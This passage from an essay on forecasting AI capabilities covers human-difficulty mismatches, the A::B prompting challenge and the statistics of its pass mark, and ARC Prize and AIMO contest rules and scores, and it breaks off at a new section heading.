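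The result at 99% is less reliable than it sounds. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think, since the survey never named a model. A more reliable finding from the same numbers is that, for all eight models, weak and strong, the simulated user gave the questions the model got wrong a bit more than a 60% chance of a correct answer. The scores of 0.38 to 0.39 imply this because nearly all of the score comes from those questions when α is 99.

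In a smaller test, participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and predicted whether the same source would get another question right. The more confident they were about a human's next answer, the more often it was correct, but this link was less clear for the models. The test had only 585 pairs of questions and 15 people answering them, but the result is consistent with people judging models by habits they learned from judging each other.

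### Whether models fail where people struggle

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measured how well the difficulty of a question for people predicts a model's mistakes. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of question: addition, anagrams, geography, science, and tasks such as reformatting a text. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 as the percentage of people expected to fail it, based on people's own judgments. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35. They gave each model every question in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers.

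On average, human difficulty was a good guide to whether the models would answer correctly. Within each kind of question, the models were right less often as the questions got harder for people, except for BLOOM on addition.

But the models also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and hardly at all on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe how a model that can add numbers of 50 digits or more may still fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then get it right when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

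People may not learn this from using the models, because someone who doesn't notice a model's mistakes has no reason to lower their opinion of it. In a second study, participants who judged whether models' answers were correct often accepted wrong ones. They were reliable only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and their newest model dates from 2023. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tests newer ones on the New York Times Spelling Bee, a game of making words from a few given letters. Difficulty for humans was measured from the results of about 10,000 solvers per puzzle. The rank correlation between human difficulty and how often a model missed a word was 0.41 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for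 Anthropic's Claude Haiku, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. For four models in the Qwen family it was between 0.28 and 0.30. Even at 0.42, human difficulty accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how the words rank in difficulty for the model. However, a spelling game is a narrow test, and it probably puts language models at a disadvantage because they don't read letter by letter.

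Models asked to make the forecast also make mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 Python programming tasks it would solve, although most could predict better than chance which ones they would fail. All the models tested either lacked step-by-step reasoning or had it switched off. Models also have trouble judging what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard questions were for students had a correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates were closer to each other than to the students' results.

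### Why human difficulty misleads in both directions

People usually call a task easy or hard according to how much effort it takes a person. Tic-tac-toe is easy because the whole board fits in view, and organic chemistry is hard because it takes years to learn. A language model has trained on more chemistry than any student could read. But it receives text in tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so spelling a word backwards or recognising a picture made of keyboard characters can be difficult for it. In Carlini's game, it was much harder to forecast whether the model would find the best move at tic-tac-toe than whether it would integrate by parts correctly.

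So a forecaster who starts from human difficulty will tend to overestimate the model on easy questions and underestimate it on hard ones. This can happen even if the model does do better on the questions people find easier. Suppose it gets 80% of the easy questions right and 40% of the hard ones, and a forecaster gives every easy question 95% and every hard one 10%. With equal numbers of each, her average log loss is 0.81, which is worse than the 0.69 she would have got by entering 50% throughout. If she had entered 80% and 40%, it would have been 0.59. Human difficulty can therefore be a useful predictor, as Zhou and colleagues found, even though people who rely on it score badly.

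Other experiments suggest why people rely on it so heavily. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people overestimate how closely the choices of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, resemble human ones. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI system's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation works well for people, since nearly everyone who can do calculus can add. People may still overrate AI on simple tasks, as they did with early models. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of using AI for simple tasks, though this concerns how useful the help is rather than whether the answers are right.

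A market doesn't automatically correct an error that most of its traders share, because averaging cancels only errors that differ in direction. If the model is public, a trader can run the task a few dozen times and bet on the results. Outsiders can't do that before release, so their best substitute is probably the previous model's record on the same kind of task, in similar wording. A contract on whether a model can do something "easy for a human" has the same confusion in its resolution criteria, whereas a forecast of a benchmark score at least averages over many questions.

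### Predicting the least impressive failure

Carlini (2024) points out in *You should forecast the future of AI* that it can be hard to remember what one thought impossible a few years ago. The thread *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* records some of those expectations. It was posted in August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4 came out, on LessWrong, a forum where many readers follow AI closely. Several contributors attached probabilities to their answers.

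They mostly avoided the naive mistake, and many chose tasks that are simple for people but awkward for a language model, such as counting words, reversing text and reading pictures made of text characters. One reader complained that this was like judging a bird by how well it swims. Another pointed out a tension in the question, because the surer you are that a model will fail at something, the more impressed you should be if it succeeds.

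One contributor was 65% confident that GPT-4 would fail to reverse short strings of English text, and expected it to do worse than an elementary school child. Days before GPT-4's release, the contributor stood by the forecast for strings of about 80 characters. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used a version of GPT-4, then reversed all three original test strings correctly, and the contributor called the prediction a miss.

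Another prediction was that GPT-4 would get the middle digits wrong when multiplying five-digit numbers, even if it worked step by step. A reader asked it to work out 12,345 × 13,579 step by step, and it answered 167,461,605 instead of 167,632,755. Somebody else then got the right answer with three prompts that told the model to multiply digit by digit, check its work, and do each addition in a separate sentence, so the first test had shown only that one way of asking failed.

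The least impressive task proposed was telling the user today's date. The person who proposed it was 90% sure that GPT-4 would get this wrong, and lowered that to 80% after someone replied that another company's model could already look things up online. OpenAI put the date into the text that the model receives before the user's question, and the proposer conceded. The forecast was about what a model could know from its training, but it was tested on a product that gave the model the date.

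Some predictions did better. A contributor who gave 85% to GPT-4 failing to recognise figures made of characters later put its success rate at very roughly 20%, which was higher than expected but still poor. Another gave 4 to 1 odds against GPT-4 writing limericks that "reliably" rhyme and scan, found the results pretty good but not reliable, and claimed a win. The contributors judged their own predictions and returned to only some of them, so the thread can't be used to calculate a hit rate. One contributor was "above 99%" certain that GPT-4 wouldn't run at a reasonable speed on a home gaming computer. A later reply suggested that even this prediction might have failed, but it cited Llama 7B, a small model from Meta, rather than GPT-4.

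## Public challenges to find a prompt that works

In the LessWrong thread, GPT-4 failed at a multiplication until somebody wrote it better instructions. Some people have built contests that invite the public to find a prompt that makes a model succeed at a task it seems unable to do. In April 2024, the programmer Victor Taelin offered $10,000 for such a prompt.

### The A::B puzzle

Taelin's puzzle, A::B, is about rewriting a row of symbols. There are four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. Taelin calls them tokens, though they have nothing to do with the tokens in which a language model reads text. Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, the player applies one of four rules, which appear in Taelin's *GPTs dumb*:

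- A# #A becomes nothing
- B# #B becomes nothing
- A# #B becomes #B A#
- B# #A becomes #A B#

So matching letters cancel and different letters swap places. The player stops when no # signs face each other. The seven-symbol string in Taelin's original post takes seven steps:

| Step | Pair rewritten | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A# B# B# #A B# #A #B |
| 1 | B# #A | A# B# #A B# B# #A #B |
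| 2 | B# #A | A# #A B# B# B# #A #B |
| 3 | A# #A | B# B# B# #A #B |
| 4 | B# #A | B# B# #A B# #B |
| 5 | B# #B | B# B# #A |
| 6 | B# #A | B# #A B# |
| 7 | B# #A | #A B# B# |

The order of the steps doesn't matter, because each symbol faces only one way and can never belong to two such pairs at once. A shortcut is to read A# as an opening bracket and #A as its closing bracket, and to treat the two B symbols as a second kind of bracket. Every matched pair disappears, and the answer is whatever remains, with the symbols that start with # moved to the front. In the string above, the A# pairs with the first #A, and the last B# pairs with the #B. That leaves B# B# #A, so the answer is #A B# B#. A prompt can therefore teach the model either the swaps or the brackets, and a model may be much better at one than the other.

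### What Taelin claimed, and what he would pay for

Taelin introduced the puzzle as "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve", according to the copy of his post in the Manifold market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*. He used "GPTs" to mean all models built on the transformer, the 2017 design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He wrote that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute, while every existing AI failed. He took this as proof that GPTs can't reason about anything outside their training data and will never develop new science.

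Taelin soon called his original statement "absolutely wrong" in the terms of his contest, the *A::B Prompting Challenge*, and said that GPTs can obviously solve seven-symbol strings. He had meant the seven-symbol string only as an example, so he apologised to anyone who had taken it for the challenge itself and set the length at 12 symbols.

Some readers accused him of moving the goalposts. They had a point, because the post had told people to show that very prompt to anyone who believed in GPTs. But 12 symbols make a better test, because there are about 16.8 million possible strings of that length, far too many to list with their answers in a prompt, compared with only 16,384 strings of seven symbols.

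The main terms were:

- the task: random 12-symbol strings, each solved in a single response of up to 32,000 tokens
- the model: any public transformer model already released, with no further training on the puzzle, no internet access and no running of code
- the prompt: anything at all, including worked examples, up to 8,000 tokens
- the pass mark: 45 correct answers out of 50
- the deadline: 10 April 2024
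- the prize: $10,000 in cryptocurrency for the earliest valid entry

Entrants first posted only a hash of their prompt, which is a short code computed from the text. Anyone who later sees the prompt can recompute the code and check that it matches, but nobody can work out the prompt from the code. Entrants could therefore prove that they had written a prompt by a certain time without showing it to rivals. However, entrants who hide their prompts can't learn from each other's, so several may spend the week on the same idea.

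Taelin thought someone might claim the prize. He wrote that he had seen some interesting prompting techniques and had chosen 12 symbols to make a solution possible. He also said, before anyone won, that a win wouldn't mean GPTs could solve the puzzle in general. So although he advertised the contest as "$10k to prove me wrong", a winner could prove him wrong only about 12-symbol strings.

### How people won

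According to a newsletter item, *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, the best models solved only about 10% of the strings at first, but within 48 hours people had prompts that solved more than 90%. The newsletter's figures are rounded, but the result isn't in doubt, because Taelin declared the challenge beaten and published the winning prompt. Bob, known on X as @futuristfrog, wrote it.

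Entrants presented the same puzzle in different ways. Meta-Sean (2024) wrote a prompt for Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, that began by telling the model to centre itself and surpass its limits, and presented the rules as a computer function to carry out in writing. Others replaced the symbols. A trader on the Manifold market suspected that models had trouble partly because of how they split "A#" and "#A" into tokens, so the trader renamed the four symbols A, B, C and D and added a few instructions. GPT-4 then made only one mistake, but its answer was still wrong as a result.

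A prompt that worked on one model often failed on another. One participant asked models to imitate a computer terminal running a program that solved the puzzle. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, made many illegal swaps with this prompt. Another participant found that Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus, made too many mistakes whatever the prompt.

Some failures came from token limits rather than the puzzle itself. One entry solved eight of 12 strings and gave a wrong answer on one. On the other three, the model reached its 4,096-token limit before finishing. From the score alone, a reader would conclude that the model got a third of the strings wrong.

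Taelin also offered $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that solved at least ten of 12 strings. The winning entry used Claude 3 Opus and cost $2.76 for the 12 strings. Its submitter said that the prompt was essentially another participant's work. A rival had solved 11 strings with GPT-4 for $1.85, and had posted the hash before the deadline but the test results after it. The rival quoted a rule that rewarded the lowest cost among all prompts submitted by the deadline. That rule set no deadline for testing. The winner replied that the test results had come too late. The rival read the rule more accurately but didn't press the point, and Taelin's decision stood.

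### How much luck a pass mark allows

Taelin wanted prompts with a success rate of at least 90%, and tested for this by requiring 45 correct answers out of 50. The two aren't the same, because a weaker prompt can be lucky with its 50 strings and a good one can be unlucky. If a prompt solves each string with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(50, k) p^k (1 − p)^(50 − k), summed over k = 45 to 50

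where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k strings it gets right. A prompt that is right 85% of the time has a 10.7% chance of getting exactly 45, a 6.6% chance of 46, a 3.2% chance of 47 and a 1.4% chance of 48 or more. It therefore passes about 22% of the time, although it isn't good enough.

Taelin let people enter as often as they liked, which makes luck much more important. An entry that is right 85% of the time has a 78% chance of failing. If ten such entries each face their own random strings, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.78^10, or about 92%.

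| True success rate | Chance of passing 45 of 50 | Chance that at least one of ten passes | Chance of passing 180 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 39% | almost 0 |
| 85% | 22% | 92% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 62% | almost 100% | 56% |
| 95% | 96% | almost 100% | over 99% |

Awarding the prize to the earliest valid entry makes this worse. If the first ten entries are each right 85% of the time and the eleventh is perfect, one of the first ten still wins 92% of the time.

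Retesting the winning prompt on new strings is an easy way to help catch a lucky winner. A contest with ten entries that are each right 85% of the time would produce a winner 92% of the time, and a contest with a single entry that is right 95% of the time would produce one 96% of the time. A win is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of contest it was. If the judge then runs the winning prompt on 50 new strings, the 85% prompt would pass again only 22% of the time, while the 95% prompt would still pass 96% of the time. The retest works because only the winning prompt is tested, so the other entries have no chance to pass by luck. With 200 new strings, the weaker prompt would hardly ever pass.

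Luck probably played a smaller part in Taelin's contest than these figures suggest. A few lines of code can generate A::B strings and their answers, so a careful entrant could measure a prompt's success rate and improve it before submitting. Entries would also tend to pass or fail together if they all faced the same 50 strings. Still, a score of exactly 45 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97% for the true success rate. Even with a perfect 50, the interval would extend down to about 93%.

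The test for the second prize was much looser. If all strings were equally hard, a prompt that was right only 70% of the time would have about a one in four chance of getting at least 10 of 12 right.

The strings weren't equally hard, however. Taelin says that a 12-symbol string takes six steps on average but can take up to 36. A prompt that solved every string except the tenth needing the most steps would still have a 62% chance of winning. It would be 90% reliable overall but would fail for anyone whose strings all needed that many steps. A judge could detect this by reporting scores separately for short and long solutions, which requires no extra tests.

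### How much of the work the prompt may do

With 8,000 tokens, an entrant can write out a complete method and several worked examples. It may then be unclear whether the model solved the puzzle or merely followed the entrant's solution. Other challenges have tried to limit this help.

*GPT-4 Multiplication Competition* (2023), posted on LessWrong, was a contest to find the shortest prompt that would get GPT-4 to multiply six-digit numbers correctly more than 75% of the time. The organiser had noticed that GPT-4 could explain Karatsuba multiplication, a fast method for long numbers, and could reliably multiply two-digit numbers, but didn't combine the two unless told how. The length of the shortest successful prompt would measure how much instruction it needed.

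One reader objected that using GPT-4 to multiply was like eating soup with a fork. The reader saw no reason why a model trained to continue text would develop an internal algorithm for multiplication, and thought people should use a better tool. The organiser agreed that a calculator was more practical, but replied that people don't have such an algorithm in their heads either and manage well enough with paper. I find no fault with either position, because the first is about whether GPT-4 is a sensible tool for multiplication and the second is about whether it could multiply by writing out the steps.

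 The reader wanted correct products, and the organiser wanted to know how far GPT-4 could get with what it already knew.

The competition had no judge and no set number of trials, so its results are hard to interpret. Participants mostly reported whether a prompt had worked when they tried it. One posted a prompt that seemed to give the right product, but a shortened version failed. Another couldn't get the organiser's own prompt to work on Bing Chat, and found one about half as long that worked "most of the time". A single correct product is weak evidence of 75% accuracy, since a prompt with 50% accuracy has an even chance of producing one on the first attempt. It takes 11 correct answers in a row to rule out a success rate of 75% or less at the 95% confidence level.

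Manifold's market *Can LLM generate a Lonpos puzzle solution before the end of 2025* (2025) would resolve YES if somebody publicly posted a prompt of fewer than 300 words that got a language model to produce a correct solution, and if other people could get one with the same prompt. Lonpos is a toy in which the player fits together pieces made of joined beads to fill a board or, in this version, a pyramid. The creator wanted the prompt to resemble an explanation to a child, with a short description and a picture. Prompts that listed the shape of every piece didn't count.

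A trader asked whether the model could search the internet. The creator allowed it but required the model to be able to produce at least ten solutions on request, so that it couldn't simply copy one. This is a sensible fix that works a little like a retest.

The rule about code is weaker because it forbids prompts that explicitly ask the model to write a program that tries every arrangement, but doesn't cover a model that writes one without being asked. Taelin avoided this problem by banning running code altogether. Even so, one entrant tested a prompt in ChatGPT with its code-running tool on, and later said they hadn't known this was against the rules.

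The Lonpos market stood at 5% while betting was still open. Like an unclaimed prize, that price is hard to interpret as a judgement about models, because people had little reason to try. Someone had to own or look up the toy, write the prompt, check ten solutions and post everything by 31 December, and the only reward was the play money they could win by betting on themselves.

People also had trouble agreeing on a fair amount of help for Sudoku. In the comments on *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*, a market about the end of 2024, one person proposed limits of 2,000 words for the instructions and 1,000 words for the task itself, and said that even easy Sudoku puzzles were in question at the time. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) later included full Sudoku grids with 30 to 50 empty squares in a library of more than 100 kinds of automatically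 generated puzzle. Even the strongest models tested averaged below 50% on a group of 18 games that included Sudoku, but this average doesn't give a score for Sudoku alone, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers didn't search for the best prompt, so a contest might have found higher scores with the same models.

### Longer strings and newer models

After the win, Taelin's terms still included his prediction that no GPT would ever handle 20-symbol strings without running code. He thought a dedicated person could solve them almost every time, and cited the human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project, who he said multiplied 20-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy.

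Longer strings are harder mainly because there are more chances to make a mistake. In the worst case, every symbol in the first half has to swap with every symbol in the second, which takes 6 × 6 = 36 steps for 12 symbols and 10 × 10 = 100 steps for 20. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it solves a six-step string 94% of the time, a 36-step string 70% of the time and a 100-step string 37% of the time. To solve 100-step strings 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right. A prompt that wins at 12 symbols could therefore fail badly at 20, as Taelin expected, though a more accurate model, or one that checks its work, could still succeed at that length.

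The Manifold market on GPT-5 tested the stronger claim. It required strings of at least 20 symbols and the wording of Taelin's original post, with only the string changed, and it allowed no tools. At one point while the market was open, the price was 79%. One trader had bought YES because Claude 3 Opus could already solve the puzzle. Others pointed out that Opus had needed a specially written prompt, which one of them called "comically long". They were right that Taelin's contest was poor evidence for this market, because it showed what a model could do with the best instructions anyone found in a few days, while the market was about what a model would do with instructions that nobody had improved.

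Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and most of the evidence on how they handle longer strings is indirect. The library by Stojanovski and colleagues includes a task called "ab", which appears to be the same puzzle, with a length of 10 on the easy setting and 25 on the hard one. They discuss results by group rather than by task. On the group of algorithmic puzzles, accuracy fell from the easy to the hard settings by 25.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 27.9% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

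*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern on tasks that people find easy but tedious. Models including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at every task once the problems were large enough. Petty et al. (2026) gave models the rules of an invented grammar and asked whether a string obeyed them. As the problems became more complex, even the most advanced reasoning models tested reasoned less and switched from applying a method to guessing. Some failures on long problems may therefore come from a model ending its reasoning too early, which a better prompt might prevent.

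These studies show that success at one length is poor evidence of success at a much greater length. They don't support the "ever" in Taelin's claim, because they tested related tasks, mostly with models from 2025 or earlier.

A newer model that solved 20-symbol strings would refute his prediction, but it might not settle whether such models can reason about unfamiliar problems, which was the question he cared about. A::B was unfamiliar in April 2024, but developers have since been able to generate as many practice puzzles as they like, and Stojanovski and colleagues published a training recipe that includes "ab". A model that had practised on thousands of strings might solve the next one easily and still struggle with a new set of rules.

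The winning prompts have a similar limitation, because people supplied the method. They showed that public models could follow a long procedure accurately enough to solve most 12-symbol strings, even though the first attempts had a success rate of only 10%. To test whether a model can work out the procedure itself, a contest would have to keep the puzzle secret until the entries were in.

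## Prize competitions scored on hidden problems

Entrants in Taelin's contest could generate A::B strings to practise on, and the winners wrote a method for that one puzzle into their prompts. Other organisers run each entrant's program on a hidden test set. The best-known contest of this kind is ARC Prize, which Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet launched in 2024. It runs on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions.

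### One ARC task

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a collection of puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and in some puzzles objects move as if pulled by gravity.

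In such a puzzle, the first pair might show a red square and a blue bar near the top of a grid, then the same shapes resting on the bottom edge. In the second pair, a bar might land on top of a square. The solver then gets a grid with new shapes and has to draw where they end up. No two puzzles share a rule. Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that most people can solve most of the puzzles and that the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

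A contestant's program gets two attempts at each test grid, and at least one must be right in every cell. A 10 by 10 grid can be filled with ten colours in 10^100 ways, so random guessing has almost no chance of success. But the scoring gives no partial credit, so a program that correctly applies a rule such as gravity but gets one cell wrong in both attempts scores zero for that grid, the same as a program that finds no part of the rule.

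The contest used the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles until 2024 and replaced them with ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. ARC-AGI-2 leaves out puzzles that a computer could solve by brute-force search, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules.

### What each rule does to a score

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), by Johan Land, lists the four parts of ARC-AGI-2: 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, one public, one "semi-private" and one private. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes how the 2025 contest used them. Kaggle ran each entry on both hidden sets, 240 puzzles in all, on four NVIDIA L4 chips, with a limit of 12 hours and no internet. The limit allowed an average of three minutes a puzzle, slightly longer than the median human attempt. Teams saw their semi-private score on a public leaderboard after each entry, but the private score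 decided the final ranking. A team that reached 85% on the private set would win the grand prize of $700,000.

Because the puzzles are hidden, a high score can't come from memorised answers unless the puzzles have leaked. Cutting off the internet helps prevent leaks because programs can't send the puzzles anywhere. It also rules out GPT, Claude and every other model that runs only on its developer's servers, so the contest measures what people can do with models they can download.

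The limit on computing power also limits how much entrants can spend to reach a score. The 2025 winner spent about $0.20 a puzzle, so other people could afford to use the same system. A failure under the limit doesn't show what a system could do with a hundred times as much computing power.

Organisers also commonly limit how many entries a team may submit, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers and each entry is another chance to score well by luck. Teams in 2025 averaged about ten entries. A strict limit makes the leaderboard more trustworthy, but it also gives honest teams less of the feedback they need to find bugs.

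Winners have to publish their code. Under the 2026 rules, ARC Prize made teams do so before they learned their private scores. Outsiders can then check the code for cheating and build on it. Case and Danger combined the 2025 winner's system with their own program, which uses no neural network, and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. However, the requirement to publish keeps away any company whose method is worth more than the prize.

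Entrants may also hide good ideas from rivals until the deadline. In 2026, ARC Prize tried to get some of these ideas shared earlier by offering two milestone prizes for ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles presented as small video games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* announces the first, $37,500 for the best open-source entries by 30 June. Tufa Labs came first with a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

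*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) makes a broad case for contests. The case is good for addressing the worry that models have already seen the test problems, but weaker for finding out what the best existing model can do. The rules that protect the hidden problems also exclude most of the best models.

### Winning scores to 2026

| Year | Puzzles | Teams | Winning score |
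|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3,543 | 91.25% |

The first contest offered only $20,000. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its winner used brute force to search through combinations of hand-written operations. Most entrants in the two contests run by the organisation Lab42 in 2022 and 2023 took the same approach. The breakthrough in 2024 was test-time training, in which a system trains further during the test on the examples it is given.

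The score fell in 2025 because the puzzles got harder. NVIDIA's team, NVARC, won with a small model of 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that it had trained on artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the runner-up scored 16.53%, nine puzzles out of 120 behind NVARC.

The 2026 result comes from the winners' press release, published by FinanzNachrichten as *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Yi-Chia Chen won with the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Vienna, using open-source AI without internet access. ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. Four teams passed 85%, which nobody had done before. Winners have an interest in presenting their result favorably, but Chen and her colleague Simon Frieder have published their code and a paper, so others can check it.

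The score was more informative than the news that somebody had won the grand prize. Before the 2026 contest opened, ARC Prize promised in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that the grand prize would go to the top score, however low, because this would be the benchmark's last year on Kaggle. A team could have won it with 40%. Reaching 85% earned a separate bonus. The 91.25% score was based on only 120 puzzles, so the system's true success rate on puzzles of this kind could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

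### An unclaimed prize and a 92.5% score

When the 2025 contest closed in November, the best entry had solved 24% of the puzzles. By February 2026, systems outside the contest's limits had scored 72.9% and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and in July one scored 92.5%. Nobody had yet won a prize for reaching 85%, but from July at the latest it would have been wrong to conclude from this that AI couldn't solve these puzzles.

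The comparison isn't exact, because ARC Prize's leaderboard for unrestricted systems uses the semi-private puzzles, while the prize competition uses the private ones. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) attributes this to the risk that puzzles shown to a commercial model might leak. But ARC Prize calibrated the sets to one another, and a 60-point gap is far too large to come from the choice of puzzles.

In the formula for an unclaimed prize, q is the chance that the task is possible *under the rules*. The failure of 1,455 teams in 2025 is decent evidence that nobody then knew how to solve 85% of the puzzles with a downloadable model on four modest chips. It provides almost no evidence about the strongest models, which couldn't enter.

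An observer can't correct for this with a fixed allowance, because the effect of the limits changes from year to year. In 2024, ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, that let entrants use commercial models and up to $10,000 of computing, against about $10 on Kaggle. The top scores on the two were close, and the organisers took this as a hint that solving the puzzles might not need massive computing power. In February 2026, the best unrestricted score was about 60 points above the latest winning one. By December, the gap between the 92.5% and Chen's 91.25% had almost gone. (ARC Prize set new hardware limits for 2026, so bigger machines may explain some of her improvement on the 2025 winner.)

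### Six days with GPT-4o

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was among those who couldn't compete for the main prize in 2024. Shortly before Chollet appeared on his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel mentioned ARC to one of Greenblatt's colleagues, who told Greenblatt that he could surely beat the existing results with a language model. Greenblatt wrote in a post on Redwood Research's site that the main work took about six days.

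Greenblatt (2024) describes the method in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He gave GPT-4o each puzzle as images and text, with prompts that included step-by-step reasoning about other puzzles. He asked it for a Python program that would turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, rather than for the answer itself, and collected about 8,000 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o also revised some of the programs after being shown their output. His software then ran the programs on the puzzle's examples and chose which ones to use on the test grid based on how well they did.

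This can work even if GPT-4o is nearly always wrong. If one program in 10,000 is correct, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 8,000 attempts have a 55% chance of including a correct program. The examples help identify it, because a wrong program will rarely reproduce several whole grids by accident.

Greenblatt reached about 50% on the public puzzles. Those had been on the internet for years, and GPT-4o might have been trained on them, so the hidden puzzles were an important check. He scored 43% on the hidden puzzles, which put him at the top of ARC-AGI-Pub. ARC Prize notes that this run used 2,048 programs per puzzle, about a quarter as many as the public run. If each program had a one-in-10,000 chance of being correct, that would cut the chance of finding a correct one from 55% to 19%, so the smaller number of programs could account for the whole drop in score.

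ARC Prize treated a result as overfit, meaning too closely adapted to known puzzles, if the public and semi-private scores differed by more than 10 points. Greenblatt's scores differed by seven points, which was within that limit. The test is rather rough because the semi-private set had only 100 puzzles at the time and the public set had 400. A system that can be expected to solve half the puzzles in either set would show a gap of more than 10 points about 7% of the time by chance.

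GPT-4o had been available to everyone for weeks, so anyone who found the right method could already have scored 43% with it. It is harder to say how much of the score to credit to the model, because it wrote the programs but ordinary software checked them. Traders on the market *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* disagreed about whether such a result should count. The method also depends on checking that takes little effort. The bookkeeper's shoebox contains no solved examples, so 8,000 attempts at her total would give her many different totals and no way to choose one except by a vote.

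Greenblatt published his method, and others built on it. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* recounts reading his post and wondering whether models might already be able to solve ARC if somebody "poked and prodded" them enough.

Choices about how to run a model still change ARC scores a great deal. In July 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official set-up and 38.3% in OpenAI's own. OpenAI had turned on two settings. One lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI titled its account *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so those two figures may not be directly comparable.

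Chollet replied that settings open to every customer are fair and that software built for the benchmark isn't. That rule would now exclude Greenblatt's scaffold, because its prompts are about ARC grids. The rule is reasonable for comparing models, but someone who wants to know the most a model can do should want the scaffold included.

### New mathematics problems

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize also runs on Kaggle, and its organisers commission new problems for it. Team Numina won the first progress prize in July 2024 with a score of 29 out of 50. ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reports that 1,161 teams took part and that the winners received $131,072 from a fund of about $1 million.

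For the second round, which opened in October 2024, the organisers raised the difficulty to that of national olympiads. The announcement, which Rute (2024) shared with other mathematicians in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, promised 100 new problems that would be "AI hard", meaning that neither brute-force calculation nor guesswork would solve them. The organisers could test whether the problems were hard for AI only on the models they had at the time.

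The third round offered about $270,000 for first place and almost $1.6 million for getting 47 of 50 problems right. By 1 December 2025, the leading team already had 38, according to the forum thread *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025). The poster thought the leaders had probably solved the easier problems and that the last five or ten might be very hard. Wizwand's *AIMO*, a table on an unofficial site that collects benchmark results, lists a winning score of 46. If that is right, the best team was one problem short of the larger prize.

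We can learn very little about ability from a near miss like this. A system that solves 94% of such problems on average, the rate required for the large prize, would still solve fewer than 47 about 35% of the time. People who hear only that the prize went unclaimed can't tell whether the system solved 46 problems or 16.

The three rounds don't form a simple record of progress, because the problems changed between them. They also don't directly measure how inflated scores on public mathematics tests are. To measure that, somebody would have to write new problems as hard as those on a public test and run the same system on both sets.

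### Coding problems that did not exist yet

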